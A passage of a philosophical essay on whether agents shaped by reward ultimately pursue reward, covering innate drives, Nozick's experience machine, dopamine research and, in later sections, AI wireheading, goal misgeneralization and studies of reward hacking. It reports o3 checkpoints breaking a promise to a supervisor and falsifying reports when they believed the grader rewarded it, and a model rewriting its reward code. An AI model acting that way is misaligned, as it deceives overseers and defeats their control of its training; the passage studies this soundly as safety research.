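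White also thought that calling exploration a drive of its own stretched the word too far. Hunger comes from a bodily lack and ends with eating, but a playing child lacks nothing in particular, isn't satisfied by any final act, and often seems to want more excitement instead of less. He proposed that people and animals have a motive to deal effectively with their surroundings, which he called effectance, and that they enjoy the feeling of having an effect. A baby who shakes a rattle again and again enjoys causing the noise. White expected this to be biologically useful because competence takes years to build and helps later in life, but the baby doesn't have to know that.

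White's motive could well be the start of an interest in mathematics. But it fits poorly with the reply to Goertzel's complaint, because that reply requires basic goals that an innate evaluator can check. Detecting whether the baby caused the noise is harder than detecting sugar, since the evaluator would have to compare what happened with what the baby was trying to do. As the baby grew into a mathematician, the evaluator would eventually have to compare a proof with a plan for one.

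### Adding drives to the list

The obvious response is to add more basic goals, and theorists still do this. *Give me five!*, which updates Freud's theory of drives, adds an attachment drive between mother and infant, partly because its earlier scheme could not explain why attachment sometimes mattered more to Harlow's monkeys than hunger did.

The most developed version is Steven Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025), which suggests that people probably have dozens of innate drives in the part of the brain that supplies reward signals. Byrnes thinks that play, loneliness and love each have their own circuits. He proposes that a single circuit handles much of the rest of social life, and that its effect depends on whether the other person registers as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about oneself. A friend's happiness produces what he calls sympathy reward, and a friend's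 good feelings about oneself produce approval reward. The same circuit would make it pleasant to see an enemy suffer or to pick a fight with them.

*Social drives 2* uses approval reward to explain why people seek credit, want status and follow the norms of those they admire. These norms can be almost anything, and its examples include cleanliness, ruthlessness, skateboarding and rigorous analytic philosophy. A teenager who admires an older student with a passion for proofs might come to care about proofs in the same way.

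Approval reward could also help with the ten years that the theorem takes. Byrnes thinks that imagining how one looks to a friend or an idol gives a faint version of the reward immediately, and that most people do this constantly, perhaps thousands of times a day. At a discount factor of 0.999 per day, a reward of 1 for the finished theorem was worth only about 0.026 at the start. If imagined admiration gives her just 0.01 every day that she works on the problem, ten years of it are worth

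0.01 × (1 − 0.999^3650) / (1 − 0.999) ≈ 9.7

or more than 370 times as much. The daily amount is invented, but almost any steady trickle of reward would outweigh a single payment so far off. The trickle does not depend on her finishing, however. She could also get it by talking about her theorem at parties, unless the people she imagines would look down on that.

Byrnes's account differs from the subgoal proposal. He thinks that when a concept is active just before a reward, the brain comes to treat that concept as good in itself. He calls the result a desire. In one of his examples, someone has good news for a friend called Zoe. On a theory that reduces everything to prestige, the person tells her in order to rise in her esteem. Byrnes thinks the person finds it good that Zoe will be pleased, and rises in her esteem as a side effect. He admits that the two theories predict more or less the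 same behaviour, but pleasing Zoe is a subgoal only on the prestige theory.

Likewise, if Byrnes is right, approval may have made the student want to prove theorems without her ever seeing a proof as a way to win approval. The origin claim would then be true only in a weaker form, in which complex goals come from reward but need never have been means to it. Byrnes still accepts something like the dependence claim, because he expects the brain to promptly unlearn a desire that stops predicting reward.

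Byrnes's account also makes reward harder to separate from thought. An hour after hearing a puzzling remark, someone may realise that it was a compliment and feel a rush of pleasure, although they have done nothing but think. Byrnes explains this with learned predictors that feed into the innate circuits. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for good reasons to believe that a spider is nearby. A predictor that has learned what usually goes with spiders can trigger the same innate reaction when the spider is out of sight. The pleasure at the compliment comes from interpreting what another person meant, so the innate circuit depends on cognition here, as it did with the proof.

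### When a drive is more than a name

Hunger, thirst, pain and sex do not explain why infant monkeys cling to a cloth mother or why monkeys take puzzles apart. Defenders of the theory can explain both by adding contact and curiosity to the list of basic drives, and can use approval to explain a taste for skateboarding or topology. But if they can add a new drive for every goal that the list doesn't explain, no goal can count against the theory. The explanations can also become circular, as when a drive to manipulate things is used to explain why monkeys take puzzles apart, and the evidence for the drive is that monkeys take puzzles apart. Psychologists had already had this problem with instincts. When the sociologist Luther Bernard surveyed the literature in the 1920s, he found that writers had proposed thousands of them.

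A long list of basic drives can be reasonable. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that evolution probably built many highly specific training signals into the brain, each of which might teach part of the cortex something the animal needs. Ten drives that account for 1,000 goals explain a great deal, but giving each goal its own drive only renames the goals. Byrnes has also shortened his list. He once thought that people had a separate drive to feel liked and admired, but now treats this as one effect of approval reward. He also used to count envy as a social instinct, and now regards it as ordinary frustration at not getting something one badly wants.

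Approval reward also has this problem, in a different form, because a single drive with such flexible results can explain too much. Byrnes thinks that people who see themselves as rebelling against norms are almost certainly following norms from somewhere else, perhaps those of a historical figure or a film character. He may often be right, but if conformity and defiance are both signs of a wish for approval, it is hard to say what behaviour would show that someone lacked it. One reader told Byrnes that he seemed to be adding parts to his model as he went along. Byrnes replied that he was well aware of the risk of inventing stories after the fact, and that much of what he had just said was early brainstorming. He added that he could explain equally well why people with stage fright might look at their audience more, or why they might look at it less.

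A drive is more than another name for the goal it is supposed to explain if researchers can identify it without relying on that goal. Hunger is a clear example. Byrnes describes one group of neurons in the hypothalamus that is active when an animal is hungry and another that is active when it is full, each inhibiting the other. The first group also makes the animal more tolerant of pain. Researchers can therefore test the claim that an animal is hungry without watching it eat.

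A need for company may also pass, at least in mice. Ding Liu and colleagues (2025), whom Byrnes cites on loneliness, found neurons in the hypothalamus that become active when a mouse is isolated, and others that become active when it rejoins its companions. The mice needed touch to satisfy this need, which fits well with Harlow's observations with cloth mothers. There is no comparable evidence yet for approval reward. Byrnes acknowledges that, as far as he knows, scientists have not found the neurons that, in his theory, mark someone as a friend or an enemy.

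A drive that appears before an animal could have learned it is unlikely to have begun as a means of getting food. *Individual differences in social attachment* cites Konrad Lorenz's goslings, which attach themselves to the first large moving object they see, as an early sign that the drive to form attachments is biologically programmed. The three-day-old monkeys at the window are similar evidence that curiosity is innate. But a drive that appears late may still be innate, as sexual desire is.

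The role of approval is difficult to test by studying development, because a child could follow norms for several reasons. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, which is close to Byrnes's view. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* instead considers whether people have psychological machinery specifically for learning norms, keeping them and punishing those who break them, and whether the motive to follow a norm may be primitive. A girl who never cheats at mathematics would hand in the same honest homework whether she was imagining her teacher's approval or simply following a rule.

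Some of the added drives can therefore be tested independently, so explanations that use them are not circular. But the drives with the best evidence are the furthest from complex goals. Hunger and touch have known circuits but do little to explain why someone tries to prove a theorem. Curiosity appears in the first days of life, but it predicts only that a monkey will look out of a window, not that a person will choose one problem and stay with it for ten years. Approval comes much closer to explaining that choice, but researchers have not yet identified it by its circuit or its development.

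### Deciding what a vague goal means

Even a complete and well-tested list of drives would not show that complex goals begin as means to satisfying them, because people also form goals in other ways. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that people deliberate about what to aim at as well as how to get it. David Wiggins made this more specific in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975). Someone may want a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday without knowing what would count as one. She has to decide that before she looks for the most effective way to get it.

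Suppose a woman wants a good relationship, which at 20 she takes to mean spending nearly all her time with one person. After a relationship like that leaves her restless, she concludes that in a good one, partners tell each other the truth even when it hurts and leave each other free to do work they care about. For her, honesty is part of what makes the relationship good, though it could be a means to a good relationship for someone else, such as a man who tells the truth because he expects lies to be found out.

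Henry Richardson made the idea more precise in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Specifying a goal adds detail about what, when, how or with whom, so that anyone who achieves the specified goal also achieves the original one. He thought that people choose between specifications by how well these fit with their other values, and that they may revise their original goals in the process. Abel and Ho give an example with the same form in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). A runner who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can combine these into the goal of running it without getting injured. Anyone who achieves the combined goal also achieves the first one, but a runner who finishes with a torn tendon achieves only the first.

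Specification can also change what a person notices. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes someone walking to a park. If she only wants to get there, she can treat all the routes as equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass her favourite café become different from the ones that don't. Likewise, once the woman has decided that honesty matters, she begins to distinguish between partners who would have seemed equally suitable when she was 20.

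A defender could describe all this as subgoaling, and formally the description works. A system like CogPrime, which stores links between conditions and the goals they make likely, could link "an honest relationship" strongly to "a good relationship" and derive the first goal from the second, just as it derives searching the garden from finding the cat. But observation can correct the link between the garden and the cat, because the dog may search the garden and find no cat. The woman would have to settle what a good relationship is before any observation could show her that honesty fails to produce one, and honesty is part of her answer.

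People also respond differently to shortcuts depending on whether they want something as a means or for its own sake. A commuter who takes the bus to get to work has no reason to take it when a colleague offers a lift. If someone offered the woman a good relationship without honesty, she would think the offer was for something other than what she wanted, rather than a quicker way to get it.

A better defence is that people try out specifications and keep those that feel rewarding. The woman abandoned her first idea of a good relationship because living by it made her restless. Reward is important here, but in the same way that the game's score is for Wayfarer, the game-playing agent that learns options first and only then discovers which are worth using. Reward selects among ideas of a good relationship that came from novels, friends and her own reflection. The defender can also point out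 that specification has to start from something. If the vague wish for closeness comes from an innate drive, even her detailed adult goal goes back to a basic goal, but as a more exact version of it, not a means to it.

### Making up a goal

In play, people take on goals that seem to have little to do with anything they wanted before. A child hopping along a pavement, for example, may decide that the cracks are lava. *In Praise of Folly*, by Junyi Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz (2024), argues that people often pursue goals that are remote from any practical use, even gathering information, and that this flexibility is valuable because even a silly or impossible goal gives structure to thinking. Someone who wonders how to get to the moon in a paper boat has to look for ideas that meet specific conditions, and may find one that is useful for something else. Other people can then use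 the idea without sharing the original goal. In earlier experiments by Chu and Schulz, young children took an easy way to a simple target when they only had to reach it, but often went to needless trouble when they were playing.

Amir and colleagues likewise think that playful and creative pursuits are hard to explain as attempts to predict or control the environment. They find it more likely that people are drawn to states such as curiosity, relaxation or absorption in what they are doing.

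Guy Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied invented goals more systematically in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*. They asked people to make up single-player games in a virtual room with balls, blocks and other objects. They collected 98 games and translated each into a short program that computes a score from a record of what a player did. Suppose a game gives the player eight throws from the bed into a bin. Each ball that goes in earns one point, or two if it bounces off the wall first. A player who gets five balls in, two of them off the wall, scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. Carrying the ball across the room and dropping it in the bin eight times scores 0, because the ball wasn't thrown from the bed.

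Davidson and colleagues could also generate new games, because the programs consist of parts that can be recombined. Their system learned from the human games which combinations were plausible and then searched for new ones. When its games were similar in kind to the human ones, judges could not tell them apart. This suggests that people may invent goals by recombining familiar elements, such as throwing, stacking and counting, within the limits of common sense. This process does not need to start from a basic goal, but it does require an architecture whose concepts can combine, which is also a considerable assumption.

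Abel and Ho remark that treating goals as reward-producing programs fits well with the idea that every goal amounts to maximising reward. But the subgoal proposal requires the reward to come first, with the agent then looking for goals that will lead to it. In the bedroom game, the goal comes first, because seven points mean nothing until the player has decided what earns a point.

Seeking pay or pleasure may explain why a child makes up a game, but it is a less convincing explanation of the particular goal the child invents. A defender of the subgoal view will suggest that every invented goal is a means to pay or pleasure, since the participants made up games because the experimenters asked them to, and children do it for fun. But the player usually has no belief that throwing from the bed is more fun than throwing from the desk. The player thinks of the bed, tries it and keeps it if it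 is enjoyable, which is again selection by reward rather than a search for a means.

Games also differ from ordinary subgoals in that the player enjoys the effort. The father in Newell and Simon's example benefits from reaching the repair shop by phone, and would gladly do so with less effort. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Dropping the ball in the bin by hand would be easiest, but it would spoil the fun. So even if a child takes on the goal in order to have fun, most or all of the fun comes from the attempt. The defender can widen the word "subgoal" to cover any goal that is useful to have, even if achieving it is not useful. But then we can no longer predict from the agent's pursuit of reward that it will take the shortest way to its goal, as we could with an ordinary subgoal.

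Mathematicians sometimes set themselves goals with a similar structure. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers. Their proofs used complex analysis, a branch of mathematics that seems to have little to do with whole numbers. Others still hoped for a proof without it, and Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found one in 1948. G. H. Hardy had said in 1921 that such a proof would force mathematicians to rethink the whole theory, so some of them may have wanted it as a means to deeper understanding. The proof had much less effect than Hardy predicted, but mathematicians still admired it. Approval can explain why a young mathematician would want to find the next proof of this kind, but only because other mathematicians already cared about avoiding complex analysis.

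## Whether agents shaped by reward pursue reward

Mathematicians who had hoped for a proof of the prime number theorem without complex analysis were presumably pleased when Selberg and Erdős found one. According to the content claim, mathematicians ultimately want that pleasure, or the reward signal behind it. The claim is related to psychological hedonism, the view, held by Mill, that people ultimately want only pleasure.

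### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, had attacked this view more than a century before Mill, in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that people get more pleasure from eating food than from swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. They already wanted the food itself, and the pleasure comes from getting it. In the same way, a finished proof delights the mathematician because she cared about proving the theorem, while a bored student who copied it out would not feel that delight.

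Some pleasures don't depend on a desire. A baby can enjoy sugar the first time it tastes it, and may want more because it remembers the taste. But hardly anyone enjoys a proof without first caring about the result, so this point supports the hedonist's view only for simple pleasures.

In *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992), Elliott Sober gives the hedonist a better reply, which is that even if the pleasure of getting something requires a desire for it, that desire may be a means to pleasure. A commuter is pleased to catch her train only because she wanted to catch it, yet she wanted to catch it only to get to work. Butler's argument therefore shows that people want things other than pleasure, which a hedonist can accept, but it doesn't show that they want those things for their own sake.

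The reply does limit which pleasure the mathematician could have been seeking. It can hardly have been the pleasure of satisfying her desire for the proof, because she didn't have that desire yet. Unless she took up the problem as people take up a game, some other pleasure must have come first, such as her father's praise.

Moore, who ridiculed Mill's account of the miser, thought that hedonists also confuse a pleasant thought with the thought of a pleasure. The idea of a glass of port may please a man before he drinks it, and this pleasure helps to cause his desire, but the object of the desire is the port. Someone who always acted on whichever thought pleased him most might therefore not choose the future that would bring him the most pleasure.

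### The experience machine

Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment in 1974 that separates a pleasant future from the things people usually want in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which a machine can give its user any experiences she likes for the rest of her life. His examples include writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, and loving someone who loves her back, which are very close to the goals in Goertzel's complaint. Once inside, the user forgets having entered and believes everything is real. The machine could give the mathematician exactly the experience of proving her theorem, even though she hadn't proved it.

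Someone who ultimately wants pleasant experiences should accept the offer, but most people say they would refuse. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) put Nozick's earlier version to 79 students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality. Philosophers have mostly used such answers to argue about what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Here the answers serve as evidence of what people want, whether or not it is good for them, because that is what the content claim is about.

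Matthew Silverstein replies on the hedonist's behalf that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to live in the real world. But this is closer to defending the origin claim than the content claim. A weaker reply is that people refuse to enter the machine because the thought of it upsets them now, much as some people avoid the dentist although they would be better off going. That may well be part of the explanation, but on Moore's distinction, these people are acting on an unpleasant thought rather than choosing the future with the most pleasure.

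Some people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine for reasons he explicitly ruled out, such as a fear that it will break down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weijers found that about a third of those who refused gave such reasons. Excluding them, about 44 of the remaining 57 students still chose reality.

### Reversing the choice

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, Felipe de Brigard (2010) reversed the usual question of whether to enter an experience machine. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in one all along, and to decide whether to leave. Each version of the story went to 24 students. If reality meant a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent said they would stay in the machine. Half said they would stay even if reality meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

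De Brigard concludes that people don't like to give up the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey. Only about 10 per cent accepted an offer to swap, although roughly half should have received the item they liked less.

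The encyclopedia article reports that only 13 per cent chose reality in the reversed choice, but that figure comes from the prison version, and a wish to stay out of prison is weak evidence of how much people value reality. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) argues that the gap between the prison and Monaco versions suggests that many people value both reality and pleasure but give pleasure more weight. Leaving the machine could also mean losing everyone the students knew.

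De Brigard's results make it harder to use Nozick's machine as evidence that people value reality, but they do little to support the content claim. Half of the Monaco group turned down a life that was presumably more pleasant than their own, and attachment to a familiar life differs from a desire for pleasure. They may have doubted that they would enjoy Monaco, though. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds risk aversion to his explanation, and a cautious pleasure-seeker might also decline the move.

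Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. About 55 per cent thought that Boris should choose the machine for his own good. Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. The survey had no option for saying that the choice made no difference, but only one of the 73 gave that view when explaining their answer. Most people therefore seem to give reality some weight, though it may be very little, since Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality in Rowland's version.

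Advice to a stranger may also differ from what people want for themselves. Guido Löhr mentions in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people who refuse the machine would still advise a stranger to enter it.

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), presented at a workshop, reports a survey that bears directly on love. Of 140 people, 42 per cent thought entering the machine would be best for them. In a second group of 101, who read that all their friends and family had already entered their own machines, the figure was 68 per cent. Both groups could expect enhanced copies of their loved ones inside the machine, but only the first group would be leaving the real people behind, which apparently mattered to many of them. A desire for the experience of company would not explain the difference, because the machine offered both groups the same experience.

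When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered people a pill instead of a machine, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how life feels but leaves the person in the real world, so about half of those asked would take a shortcut to pleasure if they could stay in contact with reality. This is unsurprising, since people can want pleasure without wanting everything else for its sake.

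The share of people choosing reality ranges from 13 to 90 per cent depending on the story, so these surveys can't measure how much people care about reality. They also record what people say about a machine that nobody has built. Still, the content claim is supposed to hold for everyone, so its defenders have to explain every refusal as caution, confusion or a hidden wish for pleasure. The surveys show that this is true of only some refusals.

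### Wanting without liking

Hedonists assume that people want things because they expect to like them. Kent Berridge, whose salt experiment with Mike Robinson was described earlier, has found that the brain can separate wanting from liking. He judges how much a rat likes a taste by its facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter liquids, and human babies react similarly.

In 1989, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine neurons that reach parts of the rat's forebrain. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube-feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They still seemed to like sugar but no longer did anything to get it. In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in mice with unusually high levels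 of dopamine. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly than ordinary mice, but their faces showed no greater liking for it.

A hedonist might say that the mice ran faster because they expected more pleasure than they got. It is harder to explain the rats' behaviour in the salt experiment this way, because they gnawed at a lever that had only ever signalled a taste they disliked. Facial reactions may not be a reliable guide to conscious pleasure, since even animals without most of their forebrain can produce them. But if they are a fair guide, an animal's pursuit of something depends on more than the pleasure it has had or expects from it.

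This is evidence against the view that all desire is for pleasure. All desire could still be for the reward signal, since dopamine had a large effect on what the animals pursued. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that to want something for its own sake is for the brain to treat it as a reward, which means that representing it contributes to the signal that drives learning. Reward is therefore central to desire on his theory without being the thing desired. Desires typically cause motivation and pleasure, but neither is essential to desire.

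If Schroeder is right, the mathematician wants to prove her theorem as long as the thought that she has proved it feeds into this signal in the right way. Her desire depends on dopamine roughly as sight depends on the retina, but its object is the proof, just as people who look at a tree see the tree and not their retinas. Reward could therefore be part of all her desires without being the object of any of them.

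Dopamine neurons also respond to a tone that predicts juice, so Schroeder needs a way to distinguish things the brain treats as rewards from things that merely predict them. Some philosophers also object that a creature could conceivably want things without being able to learn from reward. But even if the theory is wrong about desire, it shows that one can accept everything neuroscientists have found about dopamine without accepting the content claim.

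### Taking over the reward channel

Artificial agents avoid some of these uncertainties, because their designers know exactly what produces the reward. An agent that pursued reward itself would have a reason to interfere with that process. Suppose honest work earns an agent 0.6 per step. It could instead use 20 unrewarded steps to gain control of its reward channel and then give itself 1 per step. After N steps, honest work has earned 0.6N and taking over has earned N − 20, which is more for any N above 50. If the agent runs forever and discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, honest work is worth 60 and taking over about 82. With a factor of 0.95, honest work is worth 12 and taking over about 7, so a less patient agent would keep working.

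Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) considers agents modelled on AIXI that have a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to give itself maximum reward. After that, only damage to the agent could reduce its reward, so under reasonable assumptions it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. An agent with a goal instead of a reward may also use the box if it judges success by its inputs, since it can make itself see whatever counts as success. An agent that seeks knowledge has no use for the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself.

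These conclusions follow from how Ring and Orseau define their agents. The reinforcement-learning agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward, and it can foresee the box's effect without having used it. Whether training with reward produces anything like this agent is a separate question.

### Reward as a teacher

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it need not. He later specified that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. These methods adjust a network's weights after it acts, roughly as follows:

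change in weights = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

Reward enters this rule only as a multiplier. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those need not include any thought of reward. If a robot tidies up because it recognises toys on the floor and moves towards them, the reward strengthens this tendency. The rule gives the robot no reason to start caring about the reward itself.

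The rule also can't strengthen an action that the robot never takes. Suppose the robot could tamper with its reward counter but has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any episode. The chance that it tampers at least once in 10,000 episodes is about 1 per cent. If it did, and the counter then gave an enormous reward, the rule would quickly strengthen tampering. The argument therefore depends on what the agent tries during training, and on whether it can foresee the results of actions it hasn't tried.

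Planning agents are a harder case for Turner. If an agent picks the plan that it predicts will bring the most reward, it is natural to say it aims at reward. But this depends on the design, since the planners Byrnes describes judge plans by their current desires. Turner has also withdrawn a supporting argument, that agents could not come to value reward early in training because they would not yet know what it was. Language models learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it, so reward training could strengthen existing thoughts about reward.

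### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) shows how an agent can learn a goal that is neither the reward nor the thing its designers rewarded. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided monsters and jumped over gaps, so they had not lost their skills.

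The agents had learned to head for the end of the level, where they had always found reward during training. Reward had shaped this behaviour, but they still went there after the reward was removed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes another of the group's experiments, in which an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Someone watching only the training levels could have explained the behaviour in either experiment as a pursuit of reward.

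Thorstad objects that many such examples depend on very simple systems. The CoinRun agents had no concept of a grader or a reward, and may not even have represented the end of the level as a goal. He points out that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. But a model that understands the purpose of its task may also understand how the task is scored, which makes another kind of mistake possible.

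### What language models believe about their graders

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automated grader scores the answers. Models sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring to get high marks without doing the task. This behavior, called reward hacking, does not by itself show that a model pursues reward. The model may have learned a trick that worked in training and repeat it without representing the grader, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run to the right.

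In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to identify from its ordinary behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to please the grader does the same things as one that tries to help users. The researchers designed an experiment to tell these two kinds of model apart.

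The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, including articles, memos and textbooks, in which the grader preferred one style of code and another party preferred the opposite. One copy of a model learned from documents in which, for example, the grader favoured double quotation marks and users favoured single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. None of the documents described how an AI model behaved, so the models could not simply imitate an example. The measure of reward-seeking is

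gap = rate of double quotes when the grader favours them − rate of double quotes when users favour them

If the first copy uses double quotes in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but models tend to recognise this as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so. The experience machine has a similar weakness, since its results depend on whether people believe the story. Giving the grader and users conflicting preferences also prevents a model from inferring that users like double quotes just because the grader does.

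Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. The model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points when choosing between two ways of writing a loop. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the training had not worked as well.

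They then tested four saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's lead over all three grew during training, while the gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

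The effects were largest in tests of honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught another copy the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
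|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty accounts for most of the change. A second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report, gave similar results. Unlike the CoinRun agent, the late checkpoint behaved according to its beliefs about what earned reward, even when these conflicted with what it believed its developers wanted.

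Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to interfere with the tests that scored them. On the choice between ways of writing a loop, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention the exploits, and learning only the exploits would not explain a greater tendency to choose the loops the grader favoured. At least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general about pleasing graders.

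Other models provide similar evidence, but it is easier to explain in other ways. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though it never mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. However, a model could also use its knowledge of a grader to work out what the task requires.

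The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders. The results also don't show that these models would take over their reward channels the way Ring and Orseau's agent does. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to rewrite the code that calculated its reward. It did so in well under 1 per cent of trials. Any such rewriting is notable, but an agent that cared mainly about its reward score would have done it far more often.

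### Telling the two apart

Turner proposes a stricter test than Højmark and colleagues do. He counts an agent as a reward optimizer only if, besides earning a lot of reward, it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A robot whose task is to eat pizza would have to prefer getting the reward without the pizza to eating the pizza without the reward. An agent that only changes how it does a task when it learns of a new scoring rule would not qualify.

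Neither test separates an agent that wants reward for itself from one that wants it as a means. A language model might try to please its grader because high marks protect some other goal, for example by making it less likely that further training will change that goal. To separate these cases, an experimenter would have to convince the agent that reward no longer had any consequences. The three kinds of agent should respond as follows:

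| What the agent is after | It learns that something else now earns reward | It can have reward without doing the task | It learns that reward no longer has consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | Changes its behaviour | Takes the reward | Still seeks reward |
| Another goal, which reward protects | Changes its behaviour | Takes the reward if that protects the goal | Stops seeking reward and pursues the goal |
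| A goal that went with reward in training | Carries on | Does the task | Carries on |

Further training would eventually blur these differences, because new rewards can give an agent new goals. The experimenter therefore has to observe the agent before it learns from the changed reward, as Adams and Dickinson did when they tested their rats on a lever that delivered no food. Højmark and colleagues' experiment covers the first of these tests, and Denison's bears on the second. Their definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes wanting reward as a means, so the promise-breaking checkpoint may have wanted the grader's approval either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

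## Describing a goal as reward without assuming a mechanism

The origin, dependence and content claims all concern something inside an agent or in its past. A defender of reward can give up all three and say only that pursuing any given goal amounts to maximising some reward. Then it would not matter whether the mathematician started out wanting her father's praise, or whether she would accept a drug in place of her theorem.

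### The reward hypothesis

According to Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, having any goal or purpose amounts to trying to make the expected total of some number, which the agent receives step by step, as large as possible. This is a claim about how to describe goals. Physicists similarly describe light as taking the quickest path between two points, without supposing that it compares routes.

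This descriptive claim is easy to confuse with a claim about what causes behaviour. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports on a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas applied the hypothesis to people. They distinguished reward from pleasure, since an athlete may endure painful training for what she hopes to achieve. The descriptive claim allows for this, because a reward for winning can describe her goal even if the training hurts. But they also suggested that people pick up their litter partly because others will approve. This is a claim about why people do it, and it could be false even if some reward described their behaviour perfectly.

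*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the hypothesis matters for AI. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If his definition and Sutton's hypothesis are both right, solving the problem of maximising reward is enough to build AI.

### A goal that fits no simple reward

Whether the hypothesis is true depends partly on what the reward can take into account. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest experience, such as its current situation and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must use such a reward to convey a task to Bob, a learner who maximises value. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, a reward expresses it when every acceptable policy has a higher value than every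 unacceptable one.

Some tasks have no such reward, as a mirror image of one of their examples shows. Suppose an agent alternates between a red room and a blue room, whatever it does. Each room has a left and a right button, and the goal is to press the same button in both rooms, no matter which. If the agent starts in the red room and always makes the same choice in each room, its rewards repeat every two steps, so

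value = (reward for its choice in red + γ × reward for its choice in blue) / (1 − γ²)

The designer might try a reward of 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the four policies have these values:

| Choice in red | Choice in blue | Same button? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | 10.00 |
| Right | Right | Yes | 0.00 |
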